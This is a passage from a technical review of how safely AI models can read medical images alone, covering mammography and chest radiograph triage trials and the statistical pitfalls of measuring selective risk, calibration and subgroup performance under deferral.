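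Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall 15.0% lower. This comparison overstates the benefit of automation, because much of the gain came from the safety net, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Compared with keeping the safety net and still reading every examination, automation would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, and clinicians would have had over 150,000 fewer examinations to read.

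The closest prospective test of clearing examinations without a radiologist's reading is AITIC, a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. Under the original plan, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, radiologists would read only examinations with an AI score above 7, which was expected to cut the workload by more than half. In the trial, the software cleared the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, explains that every examination also had standard double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone.

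The AI strategy reduced the workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The extra cancers came from ordinary digital mammography, where recall also rose. Elías-Cabot and her team reported that detection and recall were stable in tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image. Like the German calculation, the result combines the extra cancers found with AI support and any missed in the mammograms it cleared. It is still the best evidence that a program could leave well over half of its mammograms unread by clinicians without finding fewer cancers overall.

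### Cancers that no reader saw

Most of these results count only cancers that a radiologist found. If the radiologists and the model overlook the same cancer, the test counts both as correct. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, reveal some of these shared errors. In the Norwegian program, the rate was 0.17% for interval cancers and 0.61% for screen-detected cancers, so more than a fifth of the total either were missed at screening or developed after it. In Germany, screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

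Longer follow-up can greatly lower measured sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed up 115,973 British mammograms for 39 months. The first radiologist had a sensitivity of 43.7%, about half the figure in the German simulation, while Google's AI system reached 54.1% and flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. The longer follow-up added many cancers that the British radiologists had not found, including some that may not have existed at the time of the screen, so these radiologists were probably not much worse at reading than the German ones.

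Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, mixed with normal mammograms. They saw signs that warranted further tests in 37 of the 119 women (31%) and would have cleared the other 82.

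An AI system scored about half of the 37 potentially missed cancers, and 13% of the other 82, at least 50 out of 100. But about 13% of women without cancer also score that high. At Norway's interval cancer rate, a program using this cut-off would flag about 300 women for every interval cancer it caught. Excluding interval cancers from a test would hide a model's worst errors, although counting all of them as errors would be too harsh.

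A randomized trial avoids this problem by comparing how many interval cancers follow each way of reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, which assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard double reading. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, whose upper end is just below the limit of 1.20 that the trial had set for an acceptable result. Radiologists also did 44% less reading with AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI supports reducing radiologists' reading but not leaving any mammogram to the model alone.

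Even a trial of that size might not detect the harm from clearing the lowest-scoring half of mammograms. If the one cancer per 10,000 examinations that Norwegian radiologists found among the low scores became an interval cancer instead, the interval cancer rate would rise from 17 to 18 per 10,000. That increase of about 6% is well within MASAI's margin of uncertainty. A program that stopped reading these mammograms would need to track interval cancers for years. It should also have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared examinations, which would reveal a large failure much sooner.

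### Normal chest radiographs

The chest radiograph counterpart is autonomous reporting, in which software issues reports for the films it classifies as normal and passes the rest to a radiologist. Oxipit's ChestLink was the first product to receive European certification for this, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). British rules still require a person to sign off each report. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees and drivers, AuntMinnieEurope reports in *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

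*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool, which AuntMinnie identifies as ChestLink, on films from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists labelled the films. The tool correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal films (28%), or 7.8% of all films. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal films, including one with a critical finding.

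The model's sensitivity was 99.1%, but 10 of the 130 films it cleared, or one in 13, were abnormal. Most patients in this hospital sample had abnormalities, so even a very low miss rate produced a noticeable share of errors among the cleared films. The original radiology reports were less sensitive by the same standard, at 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones. Some of the gap may reflect minor findings that radiologists saw but did not think worth mentioning.

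A second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), shows how much the share of films a model could read alone depends on the minimum sensitivity required. It used 1,961 films, 63% of which had remarkable findings.

| Sensitivity floor | Share of all films cleared | Share of cleared films with remarkable findings |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 9% | about 0.6% |
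| 99.0% | about 18% | about 3% |
| 98.0% | about 21% | about 6% |

Lowering the sensitivity floor from 99.0% to 98.0% roughly doubled the misses but cleared few extra films. When the researchers set the tool to the same sensitivity as the radiology reports (87.2%), it missed 27 critical findings, while the reports missed 14. A tool can therefore meet a sensitivity floor for all findings even as critical misses rise, so a clinic should set a separate, stricter floor for critical findings.

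The studies also differed in which films a model could clear. The 2023 study treated minor, harmless changes as abnormal, while the 2024 study counted a predefined list of them as unremarkable. Nash and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of "normal". Two tools with the same coverage may therefore clear different kinds of film.

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest prospective test in British hospitals. The study ran another commercial tool for a year at five sites without using its results in patient care. The tool classified 12,422 of 63,083 films as normal, a coverage of 20%. About 750 of these classifications conflicted with the radiologists' reports. Expert reviewers attributed 412 of the conflicts to the software that had labeled the reports, and judged 31 of the remaining films to be clinically significant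 misses.

The study's miss rate of 0.05% is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 films. For a patient whose film the tool has cleared, the relevant rate is 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400. The search for errors started from the radiologists' reports, so neither rate would include an abnormality that both the radiologist and the tool missed.

### The same coverage in different populations

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies in which software cleared between 15.0% and 99.8% of chest films. Their weighted average of 42.3% does not describe any actual clinic. It also combines percentages with different denominators, because the 28.0% entered for the Danish hospitals is the share of normal films rather than all films.

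The table compares five populations. The Finnish figures come from Oxipit's account of a test on 9,579 primary care patients. The outpatient figures come from *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, which covered 14,057 cases. The last two rows use the review's counts, which are calculated from published accuracy figures.

| Population | Abnormal films | Films cleared | Abnormal films missed | Abnormal share of cleared films |
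|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Finnish primary care | 52% | about 18% | 0.2% | about 0.6% |
| Outpatients | 29% | about 21% | 1.1% | about 1.5% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| Indian health-care sites | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33% | 0.1% |

ChestLink cleared about twice as large a share of cases in Finnish primary care as in Danish hospitals, mainly because more of the patients were healthy. At the Indian sites, the software cleared nearly everyone and missed a third of the abnormal films, yet only one cleared film in 1,000 was abnormal. In the Danish hospitals, coverage was only 8.5%, yet the error rate among cleared films was far higher, although the software missed very little disease. To judge whether a model can safely read 10% or 90% of cases alone, a reader therefore also needs to know how many of the patients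 were ill and how many of those the model missed.

In screening mammography programs with double reading, the evidence supports letting a model clear roughly half to two thirds of examinations alone, if radiologists read the rest with AI support and the program tracks interval cancers. Only retrospective studies support letting the model also recall women on its own, with the model reading about 38% of examinations alone. For chest films from hospitals and outpatient clinics, it is defensible to let a model read about 10% to 20% alone, and a larger share in check-ups of healthy people. These shares cover only films the model calls entirely normal, not decisions about single findings such as pneumonia.

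None of this evidence shows what share of diagnostic mammograms, like those in CMMD, a model could safely read alone. A diagnostic clinic would have few healthy women to clear, and a model using a threshold set in a screening program could miss far more cancers there.

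## Why can results at low coverage overstate safety?

At low coverage, a model answers only the cases on which it is most confident. When disease is rare, nearly all of these cases are healthy, so the model can be right about almost every case it answers and still miss a large share of the diseased ones. There may also be too few answered cases to rule out a high error rate.

### A fifth of cancers missed at 99.76% accuracy

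Suppose 10,000 women have screening mammograms and 60 of them have cancer. A model keeps the 5,000 mammograms it is most confident about, calls all of them normal, and defers the rest to radiologists. Twelve of those 5,000 women have cancer. The model is right about the other 4,988, so its accuracy on retained cases is 99.76% and its selective risk is 0.24%.

Those 12 women are a fifth of all the women with cancer, and no radiologist reads their mammograms. If radiologists find 87% of the cancers in the mammograms they read, as the single reader did in the German simulation, they will find 42 of the 48 in the deferred half. If they read every mammogram, they would find 52 of the 60.

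The table compares this model with three other ways of clearing women without a reading. The last row uses the Norwegian result, in which the lower-scoring half of examinations contained about one detected cancer per 10,000 women screened.

| Women cleared without a reading | Cancers among them | Accuracy on cleared women | Share of all cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 60 | 99.4% | 100% |
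| A random 5,000 | 30 | 99.4% | 50% |
| The model's most confident 5,000 | 12 | 99.76% | 20% |
| 5,000, with the Norwegian miss rate | 1 | 99.98% | 1.7% |

Calling every woman healthy is right 99.4% of the time. A hospital that capped selective risk at 1% could therefore meet its cap at full coverage with no model. The model in the example does better, leaving 12 cancers in the half it handles instead of 30, but this raises its accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point.

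Sensitivity among the retained cases is zero, because the model flagged none of the 12 cancers. That figure is not much help either. Any model that only clears women has a sensitivity of zero on the cancers it retains, whether it retains 12 or one. The useful figure is the share of all cancers that the model clears, including the deferred ones in the total. If every error on the retained cases is a missed cancer, a reader can work it out from the published results:

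share of all disease missed = selective risk × coverage / prevalence

In the example, the model missed 0.24% × 50% / 0.6%, or 20%, of the cancers. On a dataset like CMMD, where about 70% of the labeled breasts have cancer, a model with the same selective risk and coverage would miss only 0.17% of the cancers.

### Failures that a stricter threshold keeps

Lowering coverage helps only if the errors have lower confidence scores than the correct answers. Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, describe a case where the worst failures had some of the safest scores. One program outlined organs on scans used to plan radiotherapy, and another model selected which outlines could skip human review.

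In 1,167 of 3,968 records from the Mayo Clinic, the program drew no outline, although a clinician had outlined the organ. The automatic error check compared radiation doses inside the two outlines. An empty outline has no dose to compare, so the check recorded no error. Both review models the team examined passed every empty outline, and empty outlines made up about 76% of everything the models passed.

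One model passed 1,524 outlines, and the check found errors in three of them (0.2%). If every empty outline counts as an error, the error rate is 77%. Sending the empty outlines to a person would have cut the model's coverage from 38% to 9%.

In a second experiment, on public data, a stricter threshold did not solve the problem. The team mixed empty outlines with usable ones and trained a new review model. The model gave the unusable outlines such low risk scores that tightening the threshold removed usable ones first. On the validation data, any threshold that rejected all 218 unusable outlines also rejected every usable one. A simple rule that sent every unusable outline to a person worked much better.

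These figures do not measure how often such failures happen in practice, because the Mayo records include four versions of each outline, from different stages of the program's training, and the empty outlines in the public data were nearly all deliberate. But a similar failure could plausibly happen with chest radiographs. If a badly cropped image leaves out the diseased part of a lung, a model may confidently classify it as normal. Lowering coverage would then make such images a larger share of the retained set.

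### What 50 cases without an error can prove

CheXpert's radiologist-labeled test set has 500 patients. At 10% coverage, a model answers 50 of them, and it may well get all 50 right. If the true error rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the true error rate r is 5.8%, the chance of seeing no errors in 50 cases is still 5%. A perfect score on 50 cases is therefore compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%. After n cases without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on r is about 3/n (the rule of three).

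| Test patients | Coverage | Retained cases | Upper limit on the error rate if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 6% |
| 500 | 50% | 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 0.75% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 10% | 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show an error rate below 0.1%, a study needs about 3,000 retained cases with no errors. At 10% coverage, that means testing about 30,000 patients. If there is one error, the study needs about 4,700 retained cases.

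Drug researchers have the same problem when no one in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30 and warns that finding no events does not show that a drug is harmless. It also advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. With images, how well a test detects errors depends on how reliable the labels are.

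*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. The subgroup that matters most here is patients with disease. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of cancers, a test would need about 300 cancers and no misses. At the prevalence in the example, that means testing 50,000 women. The 10,000 women in the example give only a rough estimate of the share of cancers missed. With 12 of 60 missed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 32%.

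### Choosing the coverage afterwards

These limits assume that the researchers chose the working point before seeing the test results. If they choose the lowest-risk point on the risk–coverage curve afterwards, the reported risk will tend to be too low. Suppose a model makes 30 errors on 500 test images, and its confidence score ranks the images at random with respect to those errors. Selective risk at full coverage is 6%. The lowest point on the curve cannot be above 6%, and chance will usually put it below, so deferring images by this score will appear to reduce risk.

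Trying several confidence scores has a similar effect. A useless score has about a 4% chance of having no errors among its 50 most confident images. If the team tests ten such scores with independent rankings, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will show no errors at 10% coverage.

Evidence on the size of this bias comes from research on depression screening questionnaires. Researchers often choose the cut-off score that works best in their sample, then report its accuracy in the same sample. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues tested the effect of this practice in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024). They treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies as a population and drew thousands of simulated studies from it. Choosing the cut-off this way overstated accuracy, mainly sensitivity, but less so in larger samples.

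They also cite an earlier analysis of another questionnaire. In studies with 100 participants, the cut-off that appeared best ranged from 5 to 17, and sensitivity was overstated by an average of 7 percentage points. With 1,000 participants, the overstatement was 1 point. A low-coverage test on 500 radiographs is closer to the 100-participant studies, because so few cases remain after deferral.

The best remedy is to fix the threshold on separate images, as the thyroid study did. If that is impossible, the team can widen its confidence limits. For example, if it tried 20 thresholds and reports the best, a cautious correction divides the 5% chance of being wrong by 20. Fifty cases without an error then rule out only error rates above about 11%, instead of 6%.

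### Deferral for 25 conditions in intensive care

Lopez and colleagues tested deferral on a task with many rare conditions. They used intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV and matching chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR to predict which of 25 conditions each patient had, from high blood pressure to gastrointestinal bleeding. Some models used only the records or only the radiographs, and others combined both. All deferred the predictions with the highest entropy.

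The table gives averages over the 25 conditions. Selective AUROC is also averaged over many levels of coverage, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Calibration error, all patients | Calibration error, patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records alone | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.42% | 60.35% |
| Radiographs alone | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.41% | 54.67% |
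| Combined (MedFuse) | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08% | 49.20% |
| Combined, rare labels weighted more | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88% | 8.36% |

Without the extra weighting, deferral lowered the average AUROC of every model. Two other combined models gave similar results. Lopez and colleagues attribute the drop to poor calibration among patients who have the condition, which is not apparent from the low overall calibration error. As evidence, they show that conditions with larger calibration error among these patients tended to have lower selective AUROC.

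Lopez and colleagues then trained the models to give more weight to patients with rare conditions. This cut the calibration error among sick patients from 49.20% to 8.36% for the combined model in the table and raised its selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764. The other two combined models also improved, but only to the point where deferral made almost no difference to AUROC. They conclude that the weighting helps but does not make deferral reliable.

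### Does poor calibration explain the result?

The calibration figures for sick patients are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because a model can be well calibrated overall and still have a large error in this group. Suppose a model gives every patient a 5% risk of a condition that 5% of them have. It is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell patients apart. It always answers "absent" with 95% confidence. That answer is wrong for every patient who has the condition, so the calibration error among them is 95%. The error is this high because the condition is rare and the model has too little information to identify who has it.

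The results for gastrointestinal bleeding closely resemble this example. About 7.1% of patients in the training data had it. For the model that used records alone, the calibration error was 0.58% overall, 91.64% among patients with bleeding and 6.89% among those without. These figures imply that the model barely distinguished the two groups, giving patients with bleeding an average risk of about 8.4% and those without about 6.9%. Yet in a group of 10,000 patients with the same prevalence, its probabilities would add up to 699 cases, close to the 708 patients who would actually have the condition.

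Statisticians know this problem from weather and economic forecasting. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only after extreme events can make even an ideal forecaster look bad. In the paper's simulation, a forecaster who always predicted 2.5 units too high had about ten times the average squared error of the best possible forecaster (6.96 against 0.67). But on the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the forecaster who predicted too high had the lower error (1.61 against 2.12).

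The solution is to group cases by the prediction instead of the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends comparing the prediction with the average outcome among all cases with similar predictions. For a medical model, this means checking whether about 5% of the patients with a predicted risk of about 5% have the condition. Lopez and colleagues' formal definition also groups patients by the model's answer, but their calculation groups them by whether they have the condition.

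Giving more weight to rare labels resembles the exaggerated forecast because it raised the predicted risk for patients both with and without the condition. The combined model's calibration error, measured by sorting patients into equal-sized groups, fell from 66.06% to 39.99% among patients with the condition but rose from 2.90% to 20.33% overall. After the change, the model gave patients without gastrointestinal bleeding an average risk of about 40%, which would badly mislead a doctor who took the probabilities literally.

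Selective AUROC can also fall when a model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of disease, and 40 of them have it. It gives another 900 a 1% risk, and nine of them have it. The model classifies everyone as healthy, so its error rate is 4.9%, and its AUROC is 0.88. Deferring the 100 uncertain patients cuts the error rate to 1%. But the remaining 900 all have the same predicted risk, so selective AUROC falls to 0.5, no better than guessing.

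Prevalence accounts for most of the pattern in the study. For the combined model without extra weighting, selective AUROC was higher than ordinary AUROC for all nine conditions with a prevalence above 23% and lower for 15 of the other 16. When a condition is rare, as in the earlier consolidation example, deferring patients with a predicted risk near 50% removes many of the patients the model had ranked best.

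This also explains why the weighting helped. It raised the predicted risks, so the model deferred patients whose true risk was well below 50%, much like the rule that Pugnana and Ruggieri designed to raise selective AUROC. Weighting raised selective AUROC for all 17 conditions with prevalence below 24% and lowered it for all eight with prevalence above 28%. For stroke and similar conditions, selective AUROC rose from 0.560 to 0.872. If the benefit had come from better probabilities, the overall calibration error should have fallen too.

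The study therefore does not establish that miscalibration causes deferral to fail. Some real miscalibration may remain, particularly for the model that used radiographs alone, whose overall error of 9.41% is not open to this objection. Whatever the cause, a low overall calibration error, even zero, does not show that a model will defer the patients who are sick. The model that gives everyone a 5% risk would pass a 90% confidence threshold on every patient, so it would defer no one and miss every case of the disease.

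### The counts that would expose the problem

Selective AUROC and calibration error do not measure how many sick patients a model would clear. To show that, researchers need to report, for each finding, how many patients have it and how many of them the model retains and misses. The table uses a hypothetical test to show why each finding needs its own counts. The model retains 1,200 of 2,000 chest radiographs for each of two findings and raises no false alarms. Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse.

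| | Pleural effusion | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographs with the finding | 500 | 20 |
| Deferred to a radiologist | 300 | 10 |
| Retained and correctly flagged | 176 | 2 |
| Retained and missed | 24 | 8 |
| Selective risk | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Share of all positives missed | 4.8% | 40% |

The model looks about three times as safe for pneumothorax as for effusion when judged by selective risk, but it misses 40% of the pneumothoraces, and no radiologist sees those cases. Pooling the two findings would also hide this, since the model misses only 32 of the 520 positives, or about 6%. Testers should also report the raw counts, because eight misses out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

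## Does deferral still work for every patient group and at a new hospital?

Selective risk is an average over all the patients whose cases a model keeps. A low average can hide a group of patients for whom the model is often wrong but rarely unsure. It is also weak evidence of how well the model will work at a hospital whose images differ from those in the test. Researchers have found both problems with models trained on CheXpert.

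### Effusions without a chest tube

Doctors often drain a pleural effusion through a chest tube, which is visible on a radiograph. A network can learn to recognize the tube instead of the fluid. It will then detect many treated effusions and miss untreated ones, including those nobody has diagnosed yet.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested how deferral affects such a network. To strengthen the shortcut, they built CheXpert-device, a dataset of 156,848 CheXpert radiographs in which the label for effusion matched the label for a support device in 90% of the training images. Only 5,467 of the 112,100 training images showed an effusion without a device, and networks tended to do worst on this group.

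As coverage fell, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on effusions without a device rose slightly and then fell. Every patient in this group has an effusion, so every error is an effusion that the model missed and did not defer to a radiologist. Measuring confidence with Monte Carlo dropout gave even smaller improvements.

### Why one group gains less than another

Jones and colleagues explain the result with the margin, which equals the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. They measure confidence as half the log-odds of the chosen answer, so a probability of 0.95 gives a margin of 1.47 for a right answer and −1.47 for a wrong one. At a threshold t, the model defers every case with a margin between −t and t. Its accuracy on the rest is

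selective accuracy = share with margin ≥ t / (share with margin ≥ t + share with margin ≤ −t)

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with an average margin of 1, a threshold of 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. In a group with an average of 0.25, it raises accuracy only from 60% to 68%. In a group with an average of −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32% because most of the confident answers are wrong.

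Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds when margins follow any of a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve. As coverage falls, a group's accuracy steadily improves if it starts above 50% and worsens if it starts below. The second case occurred among blond men, the group on which the network did worst when it had to recognize blond hair in a dataset of celebrity photographs. In CheXpert-device, the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, but the theorem does not apply because the group's margins were skewed toward confident errors.

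Even when deferral helps every group, it may help some much more than others. To measure this, the team compared each model with a reference that has the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but distributes them without regard to group. The table shows a hypothetical test on 1,000 radiographs.

| | Common group: right / wrong | Group at risk: right / wrong | Accuracy in the group at risk |
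|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 810 / 90 | 60 / 40 | 60% |
| Deferral by confidence | 600 / 20 | 35 / 25 | 58% |
| Same totals, spread evenly | 591 / 31 | 44 / 14 | 76% |

Overall accuracy is 93% in both of the last two rows, but the group at risk does far better in the last row. A clinic could not use the even version, because it requires knowing which answers are wrong. On CheXpert-device, deferral by confidence did substantially worse than the even version for the worst group at every threshold. A second theorem predicts this when the two groups' margins have the same single-peaked distribution, with one shifted lower, as was roughly true on this dataset.

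The network's confidence may have been reasonable despite these results. The groups depend on the true diagnosis, and even a well-calibrated model can look bad when judged only on sick patients. If the matching training images were split about evenly between the two labels, about one in ten images without a device showed an effusion. A model that could not detect the fluid might then reasonably predict "absent" with 90% confidence for every patient without a device, and miss all the effusions among them. Those patients are still in danger, and a better confidence score may not protect them if the network has not learned to detect the fluid.

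Groups can also differ in coverage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that deferral can widen existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in groups with little training data. A test should therefore report coverage and missed disease for each group, as well as accuracy.

### Training for equal accuracy

Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that makes error rates more equal across groups before the model defers any cases. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, which can be low even if the network does badly on a small group. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, instead minimizes the error of the worst-performing group.

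Networks trained this way had similar accuracy across groups when they deferred no cases. Deferral then raised accuracy in the worst-performing group at about the same rate as in the even reference, although a small gap remained on CheXpert-device.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, though not for new patients. For CheXpert-device, that means knowing which patients had a device. Developers must therefore already suspect a shortcut before the method can directly protect against it. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of chest radiographs, also found that group DRO alone did not stop models from missing rare findings in some patient groups.

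### Confident false alarms at a new hospital

Deferral can fail when a model moves to another hospital, even if the model still separates sick from healthy patients well. *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (Srivastava, Patel and colleagues, 2023) studied this with referral curves, which plot accuracy or AUROC against the deferral rate. If the model's confidence scores work as intended, the curve should rise as the model defers more cases.

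One study trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from the United States and tested it on photographs from India. On the Indian photographs, AUROC fell from 0.91 when the network deferred 50% of them to 0.82 when it deferred 70%. On the American photographs, AUROC rose as the network deferred more.

The team found a real fault in the confidence scores here, although a fall in selective AUROC can be harmless. In a related model with the same problem, many healthy images from India received high disease scores. The model gave some of these false alarms higher confidence than even its strongest correct "healthy" answers, so a stricter threshold deferred correct answers and kept the false alarms. Missed disease was less of a problem because the model usually gave those answers with low confidence. Accuracy suffered less than AUROC. For the first network, it averaged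 0.90 over all deferral rates, compared with 0.86 with no deferral.

In the chest radiograph experiment, the team trained models on 191,027 CheXpert images and tested them on 22,325 NIH ChestX-ray14 images. They summarized each referral curve by the area under it, which they called "AURC". Unlike with the usual AURC, higher values are better.

For the basic model, the area under the balanced accuracy curve was 0.962 on CheXpert's own test images and 0.754 on the NIH images. Balanced accuracy on the NIH images was 0.730 with no images deferred, so deferral raised it by only about 2 percentage points on average. The curves for consolidation, edema and effusion did not rise steadily as the model deferred more images. For consolidation, performance fell markedly once the model had deferred about a quarter of the images.

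Part of the drop between hospitals comes from differences in the labels rather than the images. Radiologists labeled the CheXpert test set, while software extracted the NIH labels from reports. The share of positive labels also fell from 46–59% in the training data to 2–12% in the NIH data.

Two of the team's repairs worked well. Split referral ranks positive and negative answers separately and defers the same share of each. Domain-adversarial training trains the network to detect disease and penalizes it for using features that identify an image's hospital. The table gives the area under the balanced-accuracy curve on the NIH images.

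| Finding | Basic model | Split referral | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.730 | 0.765 | 0.767 |
| Consolidation | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.805 |
| Edema | 0.744 | 0.911 | 0.931 |
| Effusion | 0.834 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.840 |
| Average | 0.754 | 0.844 | 0.846 |

Split referral's result is more striking because all of the gain comes from deferring different images, while the model's answers and probabilities stay the same. Srivastava and colleagues prove that with split referral, accuracy rises as more images are deferred, as long as disease is more common among images with higher disease scores. This holds even if the probabilities themselves are wrong.

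That guarantee does not make the retained answers safe. Suppose 2 of 100 radiographs show a finding and the model calls 20 positive. If split referral defers half of the positive answers and half of the negative ones, the model keeps 10 positive answers, and at least 8 of them are wrong.

Domain-adversarial training requires images from the new hospital but not their labels. It may also perform worse at the original hospital. On the American retinal images, the area under the AUROC curve was 0.900, compared with 0.931 for the basic model.

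A deferral rule trained on past errors could have similar trouble at a new hospital, where the errors may be different. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared such rules with uncertainty scores for detecting glaucoma in retinal images. They tested both methods on data similar to the training data and on data that differed from it, and concluded that uncertainty scores may be a promising choice.

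### Heatmaps do not reveal the errors

Developers often display a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced a model's answer. A map that highlights the wrong regions might reveal an error that the confidence score does not. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

The researchers trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, two common designs for image models, on NIH radiographs. They then tested both on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 CheXpert images from Stanford and 3,000 VinDr-CXR images from Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about 12 findings. Radiologists had labeled the images from Stanford and Hanoi by consensus.

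For each map, the team divided the share of heat inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the score is 1.6. They compared this score with the decision margin, the distance between the model's output and its cut-off. The table gives the failure AUROC for the convolutional network's positive answers, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

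| Test site | Decision margin | Heatmap score |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, the training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 |

The transformer's heatmap score stayed between 0.522 and 0.536. Two other ways of making heatmaps led to the same conclusion.

Using NIH data, the team also fitted a rule that combined the heatmap score with two measures of confidence, the decision margin and the agreement between predictions for an image and its mirror image. The confidence intervals rule out a gain in failure AUROC above 0.011 from adding the heatmap score, for either model at any site. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding it lowered failure AUROC by 0.023. Heat concentrated in the chest was associated with slightly more errors at NIH but with fewer in Hanoi, so the rule wrongly treated it as a sign of error there.

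A false alarm can come from strong but misleading evidence inside the chest, so its heatmap may look as plausible as a correct answer's. Refitting the combination with labels from each site helped detect some missed findings but did not help with false alarms.

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should base monitoring on confidence instead of heatmaps. But in Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive answers were wrong, and keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, which is still far too high for a model to act alone.

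### What a new threshold can fix

Local recalibration is enough to fix one of these kinds of failure. A hospital could collect some of its own images, adjust the model's probabilities and set new thresholds.

Suppose a new scanner adds 3 to the model's log-odds of disease for every image. A healthy image that used to score −1 now scores 2, so the model calls it diseased with 88% confidence. Another healthy image moves from −4 to −1, and the model correctly calls it healthy with 73% confidence. If the model defers cases below 80% confidence, the second image goes to a clinician, while the wrong diagnosis of the first is accepted.

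Subtracting 3 from every score solves the problem. Both answers become "healthy", with 73% and 98% confidence. The model's ranking of images by disease risk never changed, so its AUROC stayed the same.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that recalibration rarely helps deferral if it rescales confidence without changing its order. Temperature scaling, a popular method of this kind, divides every log-odds score by the same number. In the scanner example, dividing by 2 would lower the confidence of both answers, but the wrong one would still have higher confidence. Subtracting a positive constant can reverse their order, because it lowers confidence in positive answers and raises it in negative ones.

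The external validation by Chapagai and colleagues shows why cut-offs should be reset at a new hospital. With the cut-off set at NIH, the convolutional network found 42% of edema cases there but only 0.8% (1 of 121) at Stanford. Its AUROC for edema at Stanford was still 0.83, so a lower cut-off would have found many more cases.

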